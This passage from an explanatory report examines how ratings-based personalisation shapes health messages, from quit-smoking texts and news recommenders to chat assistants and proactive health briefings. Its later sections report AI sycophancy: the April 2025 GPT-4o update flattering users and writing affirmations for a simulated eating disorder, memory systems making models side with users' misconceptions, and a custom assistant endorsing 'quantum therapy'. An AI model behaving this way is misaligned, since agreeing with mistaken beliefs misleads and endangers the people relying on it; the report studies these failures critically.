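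Explicit ratings are the remedy closest to relevance feedback. The study of divisive posts on Twitter also simulated a feed ranked by what users said they wanted to see. That feed contained less anger and less hostility to the other side, but it seemed to favour posts users already agreed with. Asking people what they want may therefore improve the tone of a feed while narrowing its viewpoints.

### What carries over to health messages

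The most useful lesson for a text programme is that removing a feedback loop may not undo its effects. On X the effects persisted because users kept following accounts that the algorithm had shown them. A text programme has no accounts to follow, but it keeps a profile of each person. If it stopped collecting ratings but kept using the old profiles, messages that had dropped out would stay out.

In Park's news app, nearly nine in ten of the articles people opened were not on that day's recommended list. Readers of a text programme cannot go around the recommender this way, because they have no headline page to turn to. A ranking that does little harm in a news app could therefore matter much more in a programme with a single sender.

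The wider range at Aftenposten probably doesn't carry over either. Personalisation compared well there because the alternative showed everyone the same popular articles. In PERSPeCT's first trial and in Taiwan, the alternative was a random draw from suitable messages, which is already varied. The pools were also small, so personalisation could not add hundreds of messages that the alternative would have left out.

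Evidence on opinions is harder to apply to health messaging. Liu and colleagues chose well-known political issues and suggest that recommendations could have larger effects on less prominent ones, where opinions may be easier to change. Smokers' beliefs about nicotine patches could be easier to shift, since many smokers have probably thought less about how patches work than about gun control. But the messages in a quit programme all support the same goal. A smoker who rates messages about patches badly will get fewer of them, which could leave a mistaken belief uncorrected. An open platform might also show that smoker messages arguing that patches are dangerous, which could strengthen the belief, but a quit programme has no such messages.

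The remedies are also simpler when the goal is known. Editors can't easily agree on how much politics, sport or foreign news each reader ought to see, so they measure diversity in general. Clinicians could more easily agree on a protected list of messages for a quit programme, which would work like the four places at the top of the page that Aftenposten's editors kept for themselves.

Bridging is a poor fit for health messaging because it favours messages that every group likes moderately. Advice for pregnant smokers, or for people who also take medicines for depression, may matter a great deal to a few people and not at all to others. A bridging rule would rank this advice low, even though those few people might need it more than any other message in the pool.

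## An experiment with one-sided news on dietary supplements

Liu and colleagues suggested that recommendations might shift opinions more on issues less prominent than gun control. Dietary supplements are one such issue, and Secară and Opre (2026), in *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News*, tested how two weeks of one-sided articles affected people's views of supplements. The researchers randomly assigned each person a fixed selection of articles instead of using an algorithm, so the experiment isolates one step of the feedback loop, the effect of what people read on what they think.

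### Twelve articles in two weeks

The 228 people who finished were mostly students in Romania, with an average age of 21. Each read 12 articles of about 450 to 500 words, one a day. One group read only articles in favour of supplements, another only articles against them, a third alternated between the two, and a control group read about space exploration. Everyone rated each article with up to four stars, but the ratings had no effect on which article came next.

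Secară and Opre built the articles from real web pages, separating the favourable material from the unfavourable. They used one page for both sides, turning its passages on side effects and weak requirements for evidence before sale into an article against supplements and putting its passage on state regulation into an article in favour.

The researchers measured attitudes at the start, after one week and after two weeks. For explicit attitudes, the opinions people knowingly report, participants used sliders to rate how effective and how harmful supplements were, and whether they would recommend them to a loved one. The three answers add up to a score of up to 300, with higher scores more favourable. For implicit attitudes, or automatic associations, participants took the Implicit Association Test, which times how fast people sort words using two keys. Someone who sorts faster when "vitamins"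 shares a key with "healthy" than with "risky" gets a favourable score.

| Articles | People | Score at start | After one week | After two weeks | Change, adjusted for other health news | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 68 | 190 | 201 | 206 | +15 | 0.30 |
| Against | 51 | 202 | 151 | 148 | −53 | 1.02 |
| Alternating | 52 | 200 | 185 | 176 | −25 | 0.50 |
| Space | 57 | 204 | 188 | 188 | −15 | 0.29 |

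The effect size d measures change in standard deviations, so a d of 1 is a large shift. Among people who read only articles against supplements, the average harm rating rose from 24 to 44 out of 100. Nearly all of that group's change came in the first week, and the last six articles lowered its total score by only 3 points.

Secară and Opre conclude that negative content had the strongest influence. It probably did, but by less than the gap between a 53-point fall and a 15-point rise suggests. The control group's score also fell by 15 points, although its articles had nothing to do with health. The researchers treat that fall as no change because it wasn't statistically significant (P = .08), yet it is as large as the rise among people who read favourable articles. If all four groups drifted down by the same amount, the articles against supplements lowered scores by about 39 points and the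 articles in favour raised them by about 30.

In the direct comparison after two weeks, only the group that read articles against supplements differed significantly from the control group, scoring 33 points lower after adjustment (P = .02). The published effect size is 0.32, but the group averages and spreads imply about 0.6 or 0.7. The group that read favourable articles scored 19 points higher than the control group, which could be due to chance (P = .22).

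Because of a technical error, members of the alternating group always read an article against supplements the day before a test. Their 25-point fall could therefore reflect the most recent article, the greater weight people give to bad news, or both. But after allowing for the control group's drift, the fall was only about 10 points, and the two groups' final scores did not differ significantly. Reading a mix of articles may have left people's scores roughly where they would have been without any.

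Implicit attitudes did not change significantly (P = .08 for the difference between groups over time). Secară and Opre suggest that associations with a familiar product are hard to shift in two weeks, or that the test is not sensitive enough to detect small changes.

Of the 345 people who enrolled, 117 dropped out, partly because the platform removed anyone who missed a day. If the articles against supplements drove away people who liked supplements, those who stayed would have been easier to persuade. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone bought or took fewer supplements, or whether the new opinions lasted beyond the final test.

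### Starting views and reading time

People's initial attitudes made no significant difference to how much the articles changed those attitudes (P = .12). But most participants started out favourable. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about one in five people, or roughly ten per group, started below the midpoint. That is too few to show whether a firm sceptic would resist favourable articles.

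Few people feel as strongly about vitamin tablets as about vaccination, and firmer views may be harder to change. *The Resilience of Attitude Toward Vaccination*, which reports a randomised trial on vaccine misinformation, concludes that attitudes to vaccination are highly inflexible and strongly shape how people process information.

Reading time didn't explain why the groups ended up with different opinions either, because they spent similar amounts of time on their articles. Careful readers and skimmers may still have changed their minds by different amounts.

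One-sided articles persuaded readers, shifting opinions even against people's starting views. Reinforcement would require articles selected to match what a person already believes. The group that read favourable articles comes closest, since its members began mildly positive and ended more positive, but they were assigned those articles at random.

### Repetition and familiarity

Secară and Opre draw on two psychological effects to explain the shift. One is the illusory truth effect, in which people judge a statement truer if they have encountered it before. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes an early experiment by Hasher and colleagues, who asked people to judge true and false statements, and then to judge a mixture of old and new statements two and four weeks later. People rated the repeated statements as more valid, whether or not they were true.

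Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 such studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. After correction for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. The effect was 0.41 for ordinary statements and 0.17 for headlines. The effect did not depend on exact wording, so different articles making the same point could produce it.

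The effect of repetition depended heavily on what people did when they first saw a statement. It was 0.42 if they had performed an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the statement was, and 0.10, not reliably different from zero, if they had judged whether it was true. Among programmes that collect ratings, PERSPeCT asked smokers whether a message influenced them, and the Taiwan app asked about relevance and usefulness. Neither question makes people check the facts, so repetition might have nearly its full effect in both programmes. Asking "Is this accurate?" could weaken it.

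The other effect is mere exposure, in which familiarity raises liking. In a classic experiment from the 1960s, people looked at Chinese characters they couldn't read for about two seconds at a time, some once and others up to 25 times. They then guessed what the characters meant, and gave more positive meanings to those they had seen more often. The first few exposures made the most difference, so further exposure adds little liking for a word or product that is already familiar. Later research found that liking eventually falls with more repetition, which is consistent with message fatigue.

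Mere exposure can't explain why opinions of supplements fell. The articles on both sides repeatedly used words such as "vitamins" and "minerals", so familiarity alone would have made both groups like supplements more. The illusory truth effect could have contributed, because the articles against supplements repeated points about side effects and weak evidence. But they also gave readers new reasons to worry, which could have lowered opinions through ordinary persuasion. Secară and Opre think argument quality is an unlikely explanation because the groups trusted their articles equally. But equal trust shows only that neither side seemed more credible, and people can still be persuaded by arguments they trust. To separate the effects of repetition and persuasion, an experiment would need one group that read the same few claims 12 times and another that read new claims each day.

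### Searching in line with beliefs

Outside an experiment, people partly choose which side they read. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, examined this choice in 21 studies, many about caffeine, with 9,906 participants. In one, 713 people named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, rated how healthy they thought it was, and wrote a search term to find out more. People who thought it was healthier tended to write terms that leaned more towards benefits (correlation 0.34). Only 8% said they were trying to confirm their view. The correlation was weaker (0.13) for caffeine, a topic the researchers assigned.

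The wording then affected what people believed. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for the benefits of caffeine, its risks, or both. Afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 7 where higher means healthier, people rated caffeine 5.06 on average if they had searched for benefits, 3.51 for risks and 4.43 for both. In a similar study, people named their own food or drink, and a custom search engine secretly showed them results about either its benefits or its risks. Those who saw benefits rated it 4.30 on average, and those who saw risks rated it 3.62. The paper reports an effect size of 1.97 for this gap, but its other statistics imply about 0.35, a small to moderate effect.

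One search could also change behaviour. In a Dutch laboratory experiment with 346 students, 52% of those assigned to search for caffeine's benefits chose to take home a caffeinated energy drink rather than a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those assigned to search for its risks.

Another study asked 751 people what they believed about caffeine before and after they searched. Half used their own search term and half used the broad term "caffeine health benefits and risks". Each extra point of initial belief was associated with 0.64 extra points afterwards among people who used their own term, and 0.55 among those who used the broad one. Two people who started four points apart would therefore end up about 2.6 points apart after their own searches and 2.2 after the broad one.

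The gap shrank in both cases, so on average even the narrow searches only slowed the change in opinions and didn't make them more extreme. The direction of the search term accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.64 link between old and new beliefs, or about 7%. The rest came from something else, such as people trusting what they already thought.

Leung and Urminsky then tried several remedies. A second search made no difference. Asking people beforehand to consider how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs roughly halved the gap between those who searched for benefits and those who searched for risks, from 1.67 points to 0.87. Changing the search results also affected beliefs, and took no effort from users. In a study of 193 people, one group got ordinary Google results for their own terms. The other got a list that alternated those results with results for "caffeine health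 risks and benefits", and rated caffeine healthier afterwards (4.72 against 4.22). Leung and Urminsky describe this as better belief updating. But the study compared only the groups' average beliefs after the search, so it doesn't show whether people with opposing views moved closer together.

People found the broader results just as relevant and useful as the narrow ones, so relevance ratings would not push a system that learns from them towards either list. Leung and Urminsky expect smaller benefits from broad results on topics where people hold strong views.

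### Which links have been tested

Feedback can reinforce a belief only if the belief influences the ratings, the ratings narrow the messages, and the narrower messages strengthen the belief, which then influences the next ratings.

There is good evidence that beliefs influence ratings. In *I was right about vaccination*, Meppelink, Smit and colleagues (2019) showed 480 Dutch parents of young children one text that presented vaccination positively and one that presented it negatively. Parents rated the text that matched their beliefs as more credible, more convincing and more useful, on a scale that included the word "relevant". Parents with better health literacy, the ability to understand and use health information, showed more of this bias when rating how convincing the texts were. A high relevance rating can therefore partly reflect agreement. A low rating can also be a defensive reaction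 to a threatening message, as it can be for smokers who have reason to be afraid.

The second link depends on the system. In Taiwan, the algorithm ignored a smoker's own ratings, so a smoker's beliefs could not influence which messages that person received. In the exercise study, the approaches that learned from ratings sent a more varied mix of messages than the language model did. Secară and Opre provide the clearest health evidence for the third link, but they made the news in their study one-sided by design. A real feedback loop would usually produce a milder imbalance, closer to the study's alternating articles than to its 12 articles on the same side.

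One laboratory study, *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence* by Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner, ran a complete feedback loop, though participants had no prior beliefs for it to reinforce. They learned to sort invented, crystal-like aliens by features such as brightness and curvature, which they uncovered by clicking on boxes. A profile recorded how likely each person was to look at each feature, much like the smoker's profile of topics. The algorithm used it to pick aliens that made it easier to keep clicking in the same way.

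Dolan (2025), in *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds*, reports that among the 200 participants analysed, those who learned through the algorithm looked at fewer features and later made more errors sorting invented aliens than those who saw a random assortment. They were often confident in their wrong answers, especially about kinds of alien they had rarely or never seen. Feedback can therefore make people confident in mistaken beliefs. However, the system learned from clicks, and participants had no prior opinions about the aliens.

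### An experiment on the whole chain

A trial of the full chain could start from the Taiwan design and follow smokers' beliefs about nicotine patches. It would need similar numbers of smokers who do and don't trust patches. The message pool would have to cover both the benefits and drawbacks of patches accurately, because a one-sided pool can't reinforce the opposite belief.

Researchers would randomly assign smokers to three groups, and everyone would rate each message they received. In the first group, each person's own ratings would determine the next message. In the second, messages would be chosen at random. Each person in the third group would be paired with someone in the first who held the opposite belief, and would receive the messages picked for that partner. These messages would be just as narrow but would not match what the recipient already thought. If people in the third group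 moved towards their partner's view, narrow messages would be persuading them, as in the supplement experiment. If the messages reinforced existing views, people in the first group would become surer of their starting view than similar people in the second.

Suppose distrustful smokers start at 2 on a 7-point scale and trusting ones at 6. If random messages move them to 3 and 5 but messages chosen using their ratings leave them at 2 and 6, feedback has stopped them from updating, which is the kind of effect Leung and Urminsky found. If the chosen messages move them to 1.5 and 6.5, feedback has strengthened their beliefs. A single survey at the end could not tell these outcomes apart, so the researchers would need to ask about beliefs at the start, every month, and again some months after the last message. They would also have to log the messages each person received, to check whether the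 ratings had narrowed the mix.

The trial would have to be large. In Leung and Urminsky's study of 751 people, the difference between their own search terms and the broad one was only just significant (P = .029). To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size, the trial would need about 1,230 people in the first two groups combined. If a third dropped out, as in the supplement experiment, the researchers would have to enrol about 1,850, plus more than 900 for the third group. They would probably also have to pay people to give ratings, since the feedback loop depends on them and many of PERSPeCT's unpaid users never gave any.

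## Chat assistants that adapt health answers to the user

A quit-smoking programme can send only the messages in its pool, whereas a chat assistant such as ChatGPT uses a large language model to write a new answer to every question. The wording of the question, the person's past chats and other people's ratings can therefore all change what the answer contains. In *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health.

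Ratings and chats can shape an assistant's health answers in two ways. A company can train the model on ratings from all its users, which changes the answers everyone gets. The assistant can also adapt to one person by keeping notes about them, called a memory or profile, which are given to the model with each new question. The model stays the same, but a smoker who complained about nicotine patches in March may get a different answer about quitting in June. Most of these notes come from what people write, not from ratings, so much of this adaptation is closer to ordinary tailoring than to relevance feedback.

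Chat assistants don't select from a pool of messages, so there is no list of messages that a person could have received but didn't. Researchers can instead ask the same question with the assistant's memory switched off, or with someone else's profile, and compare the treatments and viewpoints in the answers. They need this comparison because a model can favour some content without any feedback. For example, GPT-4 Turbo favoured the benefits of exercise when it chose its own techniques.

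### Training on everyone's ratings

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. Users complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder, described embracing hunger and dizziness, and asked for affirmations celebrating that state, which ChatGPT wrote. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

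The company explained how this happened in two posts. Late in training, the model writes answers to a prompt, and several reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, safety, helpfulness and whether users like them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, and that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

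Giving user approval more weight in the reward can favour an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects them. In an invented example, a smoker writes that nicotine patches are as bad as cigarettes. One answer corrects the mistake and scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval. Another agrees with the smoker and scores 0.3 for accuracy and 0.9 for approval. If accuracy counts for 80% of the reward and approval for 20%, the correction gets the higher reward, 0.80 to 0.42. If accuracy counts for 40% and approval for 60%, the agreeable answer does, 0.66 to 0.60. The order reverses once approval counts for more than about 55%.

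OpenAI did not publish its real weights, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company initially judged that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have caused the flattery. The episode therefore doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

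Like the new training signal, OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on user approval. The company gave the update to a small number of users, who liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well. A fault that pleased users could therefore get through both training and testing.

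A smoker's star ratings can narrow what that smoker is told, but the thumbs ratings did not narrow answers for any one person, because everyone got the same model. However, a model that agrees with its user gives opposite answers to people with opposite views. A smoker who fears patches and one who trusts them could each find more support for their existing view, even if the assistant had stored nothing about either. It is unknown whether any users' beliefs grew stronger, because neither post includes measurements of them and the update was in use for less than a week.

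In the earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let such problems block a launch. The tests address the fault more directly than the new weighting does, because a smoker can stay satisfied for years with an assistant that repeats their mistaken view of nicotine patches.

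### Health summaries written for one reader

*RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understand medical research better when a language model adapts the summary to them. Fifty US adults with no medical training completed all the stages. Each read about six reviews from Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, giving 300 pairs of reader and summary.

For the first three reviews, people read the plain-language summary by Cochrane's experts. For the other three, they asked a chatbot running GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and the model then wrote a new summary based on the review and their questions. After each summary, they answered comprehension questions chosen by medical experts and rated the text from 1 to 5 on nine scales.

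The average comprehension score was 9.83 with the personalised summaries and 9.03 with the experts' summaries (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.21 to 1.39). Of the 50 people, 27 scored higher with the personalised summaries, 13 scored lower and 10 scored the same. Eight of the 13 lower scores were lower by a single point. In some of the other five cases, the conversation had added speculation or moved away from the review's main findings.

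Personalised summaries also got higher ratings on all nine scales, with gains ranging from 0.17 points for coverage of key content to 0.45 for explaining unfamiliar ideas. But the ratings were almost unrelated to comprehension, with every correlation between −.08 and .08, although with only 50 people, a true correlation as high as about .35 would still fit these data. Even so, the result is a warning for any system that learns from ratings, because people who rated a summary highly had not necessarily understood it better.

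The two halves of the study differed in more than personalisation. Participants asked questions in one half and only read in the other, so they may have learned from the chat before they saw the summary. A model wrote one set of texts and experts wrote the other, and the texts differed in length and style. The experts' summaries always came first, so practice could have helped with the later ones. Chan and colleagues acknowledge these limits. A third set of summaries, written by the same model but not tailored to the reader, would have separated the effect of tailoring from the effect of the writer.

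They did make that comparison in a second experiment, which had no readers. Five language models wrote summaries with and without information about the participants. GPT-5.2, one of the five, then checked the explanations that each summary had added against five extracts from PubMed, a database of medical papers. This gave a factuality score from 0 to 1:

| Model | No information about the reader | Profile as a list of facts | Profile as a first-person story |
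|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.671 | 0.515 | 0.582 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.642 | 0.509 | 0.488 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.606 | 0.505 | 0.589 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.628 | 0.550 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.596 | 0.456 | 0.534 |

Factuality fell in every case, and also when the models received earlier questions from the same person or from similar people instead of a profile. The summaries stayed closer to the review, and GPT-5.2's faithfulness score fell only from 0.976 to 0.952 when it had the list of facts. The drop in factuality came mostly from what the models added to help the reader. Some of those additions may have been true, since five short extracts can't confirm every correct statement and a summary that explains more contains more statements to check.

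In return, the personalised summaries met more of the needs people had expressed. With the list of facts, GPT-5.2's summaries included 55% of the requested explanations, up from 33%. The share was about 50% when the model used questions from similar readers, the closest of these methods to collaborative filtering.

RELAY also reports a "bias reinforcement" score, which is the proportion of summaries that introduce or amplify biased framing of protected groups, such as people of a particular race or sex. It was zero for GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 and highest, at 6.5%, for the small Qwen model with a first-person story. The score does not measure whether readers became surer of their own beliefs, and the study did not test this.

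The researchers scored how well a summary covered what the reader had asked about, but did not measure the range of information it included. If a reader with diabetes asked three questions about side effects, a summary that dealt mainly with side effects could score well while leaving out most of the evidence on benefits. The comprehension questions partly guard against this because they covered the same main findings for every reader.

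### Whether memory makes an assistant more agreeable

A profile can improve an explanation without changing the facts, for instance by defining a term the reader doesn't know. The risk to the reader's beliefs comes when the profile contains an opinion and the model adapts its answer to fit it.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes a test using long generated conversations in which a simulated user expressed a misconception, followed by a question that the misconception would answer wrongly. Across five language models and three memory systems, the assistants sided with the user's mistake more often when they worked from a memory system than when they had the old chats. Extracting notes from the conversations added substantially to the problem.

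The researchers recommend storing the assistant's side of the conversation as well, or a summary of the whole exchange, which suggests that the problem comes from remembering only what the user said. For example, if a smoker writes that patches are as bad as cigarettes and the assistant explains that they aren't, a memory system that records only facts about the user might keep "believes patches are as harmful as cigarettes" and lose the correction, so that months later the note looks like a preference.

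The effect was less uniform in other tests. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links memory profiles to more agreement in some models but not in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model was poor at building profiles. Giving GPT 5.1 background about the user did not make it more sycophantic. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

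Personalisation can even make a model less likely to accept the user's framing of a problem. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), which covers nine models, found this effect when people asked for open-ended personal advice, although the personalised answers also offered more emotional support and hedged more. Personalisation had no consistent effect on framing when people asked who was to blame in a quarrel. An assistant's warm tone is therefore a poor sign that it has endorsed a user's belief. For example, a smoker who is afraid of patches could get an answer that sympathises with the fear and still corrects the mistaken belief behind it.

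An assistant with memory can also wrongly agree that the user told it something earlier, which a rated message service can't do. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for assistants with memory, includes questions about things the user never told the assistant. A patient might write "as I mentioned, my doctor told me to stop the tablets" when the assistant has no record of this. If the assistant goes along with it, it makes a false recollection look like a medical instruction.

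Researchers need three versions of each question to tell whether an assistant is agreeing with a particular person or becomes more agreeable whenever it has a profile. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses the question alone, the question with a description of the user, and the question with a description of someone as different from the user as possible. If agreement rises as much with the other person's description as with the user's own, the assistant isn't responding to the user's views in particular. The same design would work for health questions, with profiles of people who trust and distrust a treatment.

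### Confirmation bias in health searches

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Lopez‐Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence–mediated confirmation bias in health information seeking*, argue that chat assistants can deepen it at three points. People phrase questions to match their beliefs, as Leung and Urminsky's participants tended to do. They prefer answers that agree with them, and they challenge answers that don't, which takes only one more message in a chat.

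Search engines raise the same problems, but the argument is that chat makes it easier for them to arise. A person who dislikes a page of search results has to think of another query and read again, while a chat user can object to an answer and get a new one that takes the objection into account. The assistant can also write an argument that fits the person's fears and appears on no website. Because the conversation is private, researchers and regulators can't easily see how often this happens.

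To illustrate, Lopez‐Lopez and colleagues wrote as a frightened patient who wants to avoid conventional treatment and has heard good things about "quantum therapy". They held the same conversation with the standard ChatGPT, running the o1 model, and with a custom version they had instructed to be friendlier and keep the user engaged. Anyone can make a custom version by writing instructions. When the patient called conventional treatment poison, the standard version sympathised, pointed out the lack of scientific support for quantum therapy and explained how to check the claims. The custom version shared the patient's enthusiasm and raised no doubts.

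Two scripted chats can't show how often either response occurs, and Lopez‐Lopez and colleagues present them only as illustrations. But the same underlying product corrected the patient in one configuration and encouraged the patient in another, so the risk came from the instructions at least as much as from the technology. People who dislike being corrected can also choose the assistant that doesn't correct them, which would narrow what they hear even if they never rate an answer.

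Two studies support parts of the argument. In 2024 Nikhil Sharma, Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao compared a chat-based search tool with a conventional one on contested public issues. People asked more one-sided questions when they used chat, and even more when the researchers had set the model to support the user's views. In 2025 Shan Chen, Danielle Bitterman and colleagues asked five models to write illogical medical advice, such as telling people to avoid Tylenol because of new side effects and take acetaminophen instead. The models could identify the two as the same drug, but some complied with every request. They refused more often when the researchers gave them permission to refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first. The test used 2024 models and measured compliance with requests, not agreement with a patient's belief.

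There is also good evidence that a chat assistant can weaken a belief. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported on 2,190 Americans who each believed a conspiracy theory, in some cases one about Covid-19. Each person described the theory and the evidence that convinced them, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to change the person's mind. Belief fell by 20% on average and had not risen again two months later.

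That experiment relied on adaptation too. The model could respond to the evidence each person gave, which a leaflet or fixed message can't do. Telling an assistant what one believes can therefore lead to either outcome, depending on whether its designers want it to persuade users or please them. An ordinary assistant isn't instructed to change anyone's mind, and someone seeking reassurance might leave the conversation sooner than a paid participant would.

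Lopez‐Lopez and colleagues recommend that people try contrasting versions of a question and consider the opposite of what they believe, a technique that roughly halved the gap between Leung and Urminsky's two groups of caffeine searchers. They also recommend that assistants flag sound evidence that contradicts the user. The assistant is more likely than the user to bring up such evidence, since a person who is sure about quantum therapy has little reason to try a contrasting question.

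### Briefings that people can rate

Assistants no longer wait for a question. Several now send health messages or daily summaries unprompted and let people react to them, which brings back the feedback loop of the smoking programmes, with a language model in place of the message pool:

| Service | What it sends | How people can respond | What the company says the response does |
|---|---|---|---|
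| ChatGPT Pulse | Daily summaries of overnight research | Thumbs up or down, or a written request | Helps to choose that person's later topics |
| Copilot Health | "Insight" cards about the person's health | Dismiss a card | Copilot Health considers it when writing new cards |
| Google Health Coach | Messages in the morning, in the evening and after workouts | Rate how hard a workout was | Makes later recommendations more personal |
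| Gemini Daily Brief | Tasks and goals from email, calendar and chats | "Helpful" or "Not helpful" | Guides how Gemini personalises the brief |

Copilot Health fits the definition of relevance feedback most closely. According to Microsoft's *About Copilot Health*, people can dismiss cards they don't find helpful or relevant, and this influences the cards they get later. The cards draw on a health profile, past conversations and connected wearables. One person's data never shapes another person's cards, and Microsoft doesn't train its models on what people share in the service. Feedback therefore affects only the person who gives it, unlike in the GPT-4o update. The service was in preview for US subscribers in 2026.

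Pulse covers any subject, including health. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse* lists memories, ratings, requests, connected apps and news among the things that decide its topics, and gives the goal as balancing personalisation with discovery. *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* adds that people can view and delete their past feedback. This gives them a way to undo any narrowing the feedback caused, which a smoker in PERSPeCT didn't have. Pulse can also widen what someone hears about. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, wrote in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* that it had told her about emerging treatments for her health condition, though she was promoting the product.

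In the news report *OpenAI really, really wants you to start your day with ChatGPT Pulse*, an OpenAI representative said a person's feedback would improve only their own Pulse. Asked whether the briefings could push someone into an echo chamber, the representative mentioned safety filters and said the company's teams were looking into it. Filters that remove harmful items wouldn't prevent an echo chamber, because a run of accurate articles about the dangers of one drug could still give a reader a lopsided view.

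OpenAI limited Pulse to its Pro subscribers, and the *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for late September and October do not mention it. They do announce personal explanations of a user's health records and "dots", agents that work between conversations and can text their owners updates. Google's briefings have spread more widely. Google made its Health Coach available worldwide in May 2026, and according to Android Authority's *Google finally brings Gemini Daily Brief to free users* (2026), people in the US no longer need a subscription for the daily brief.

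The responses in the table don't all carry the same information. Feedback that a workout felt too hard reflects the person's fitness rather than their interest in the subject, so using it to adjust the next session is unlikely to narrow what they are told. A thumbs-up on a message is closer to a relevance rating. In *Hands on with Fitbit's personal health coach*, an article on Google's own blog, McHugh-Johnson (2025) describes giving a thumbs-up to insights about sugar and sleep and asking the coach for more like them.

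Dismissing a card is as ambiguous as a low star rating. Someone might dismiss a reminder about a blood pressure check because they have already had it or because they are afraid of the result. According to Google's help page, Gemini's brief has separate options for marking an item complete, dismissing it and calling it unhelpful. A health service that recorded these responses separately could stop reminding people who have had the check and keep reminding people who are avoiding it.

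It is unclear how strongly any of these responses changes later messages, because the companies describe the effect in a sentence or two and give no figures. One reviewer for Android Authority found the effect too weak. When the reviewer told Google's coach that travel or anxiety had disrupted their routine, the replies worked briefly, but then the nagging resumed. The coach was failing to adapt to this reviewer's feedback, so the feedback was not narrowing what the reviewer was told.

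Outsiders could test for narrowing with the method researchers used on TikTok. They would set up pairs of accounts with the same invented health profile, have one account in each pair dismiss every card about heart disease while the other dismissed cards at random, and compare the topics each received over the following month. They would also need to read the cards, because a count of topics would miss changes within a topic, as the count of techniques did with the exercise messages.
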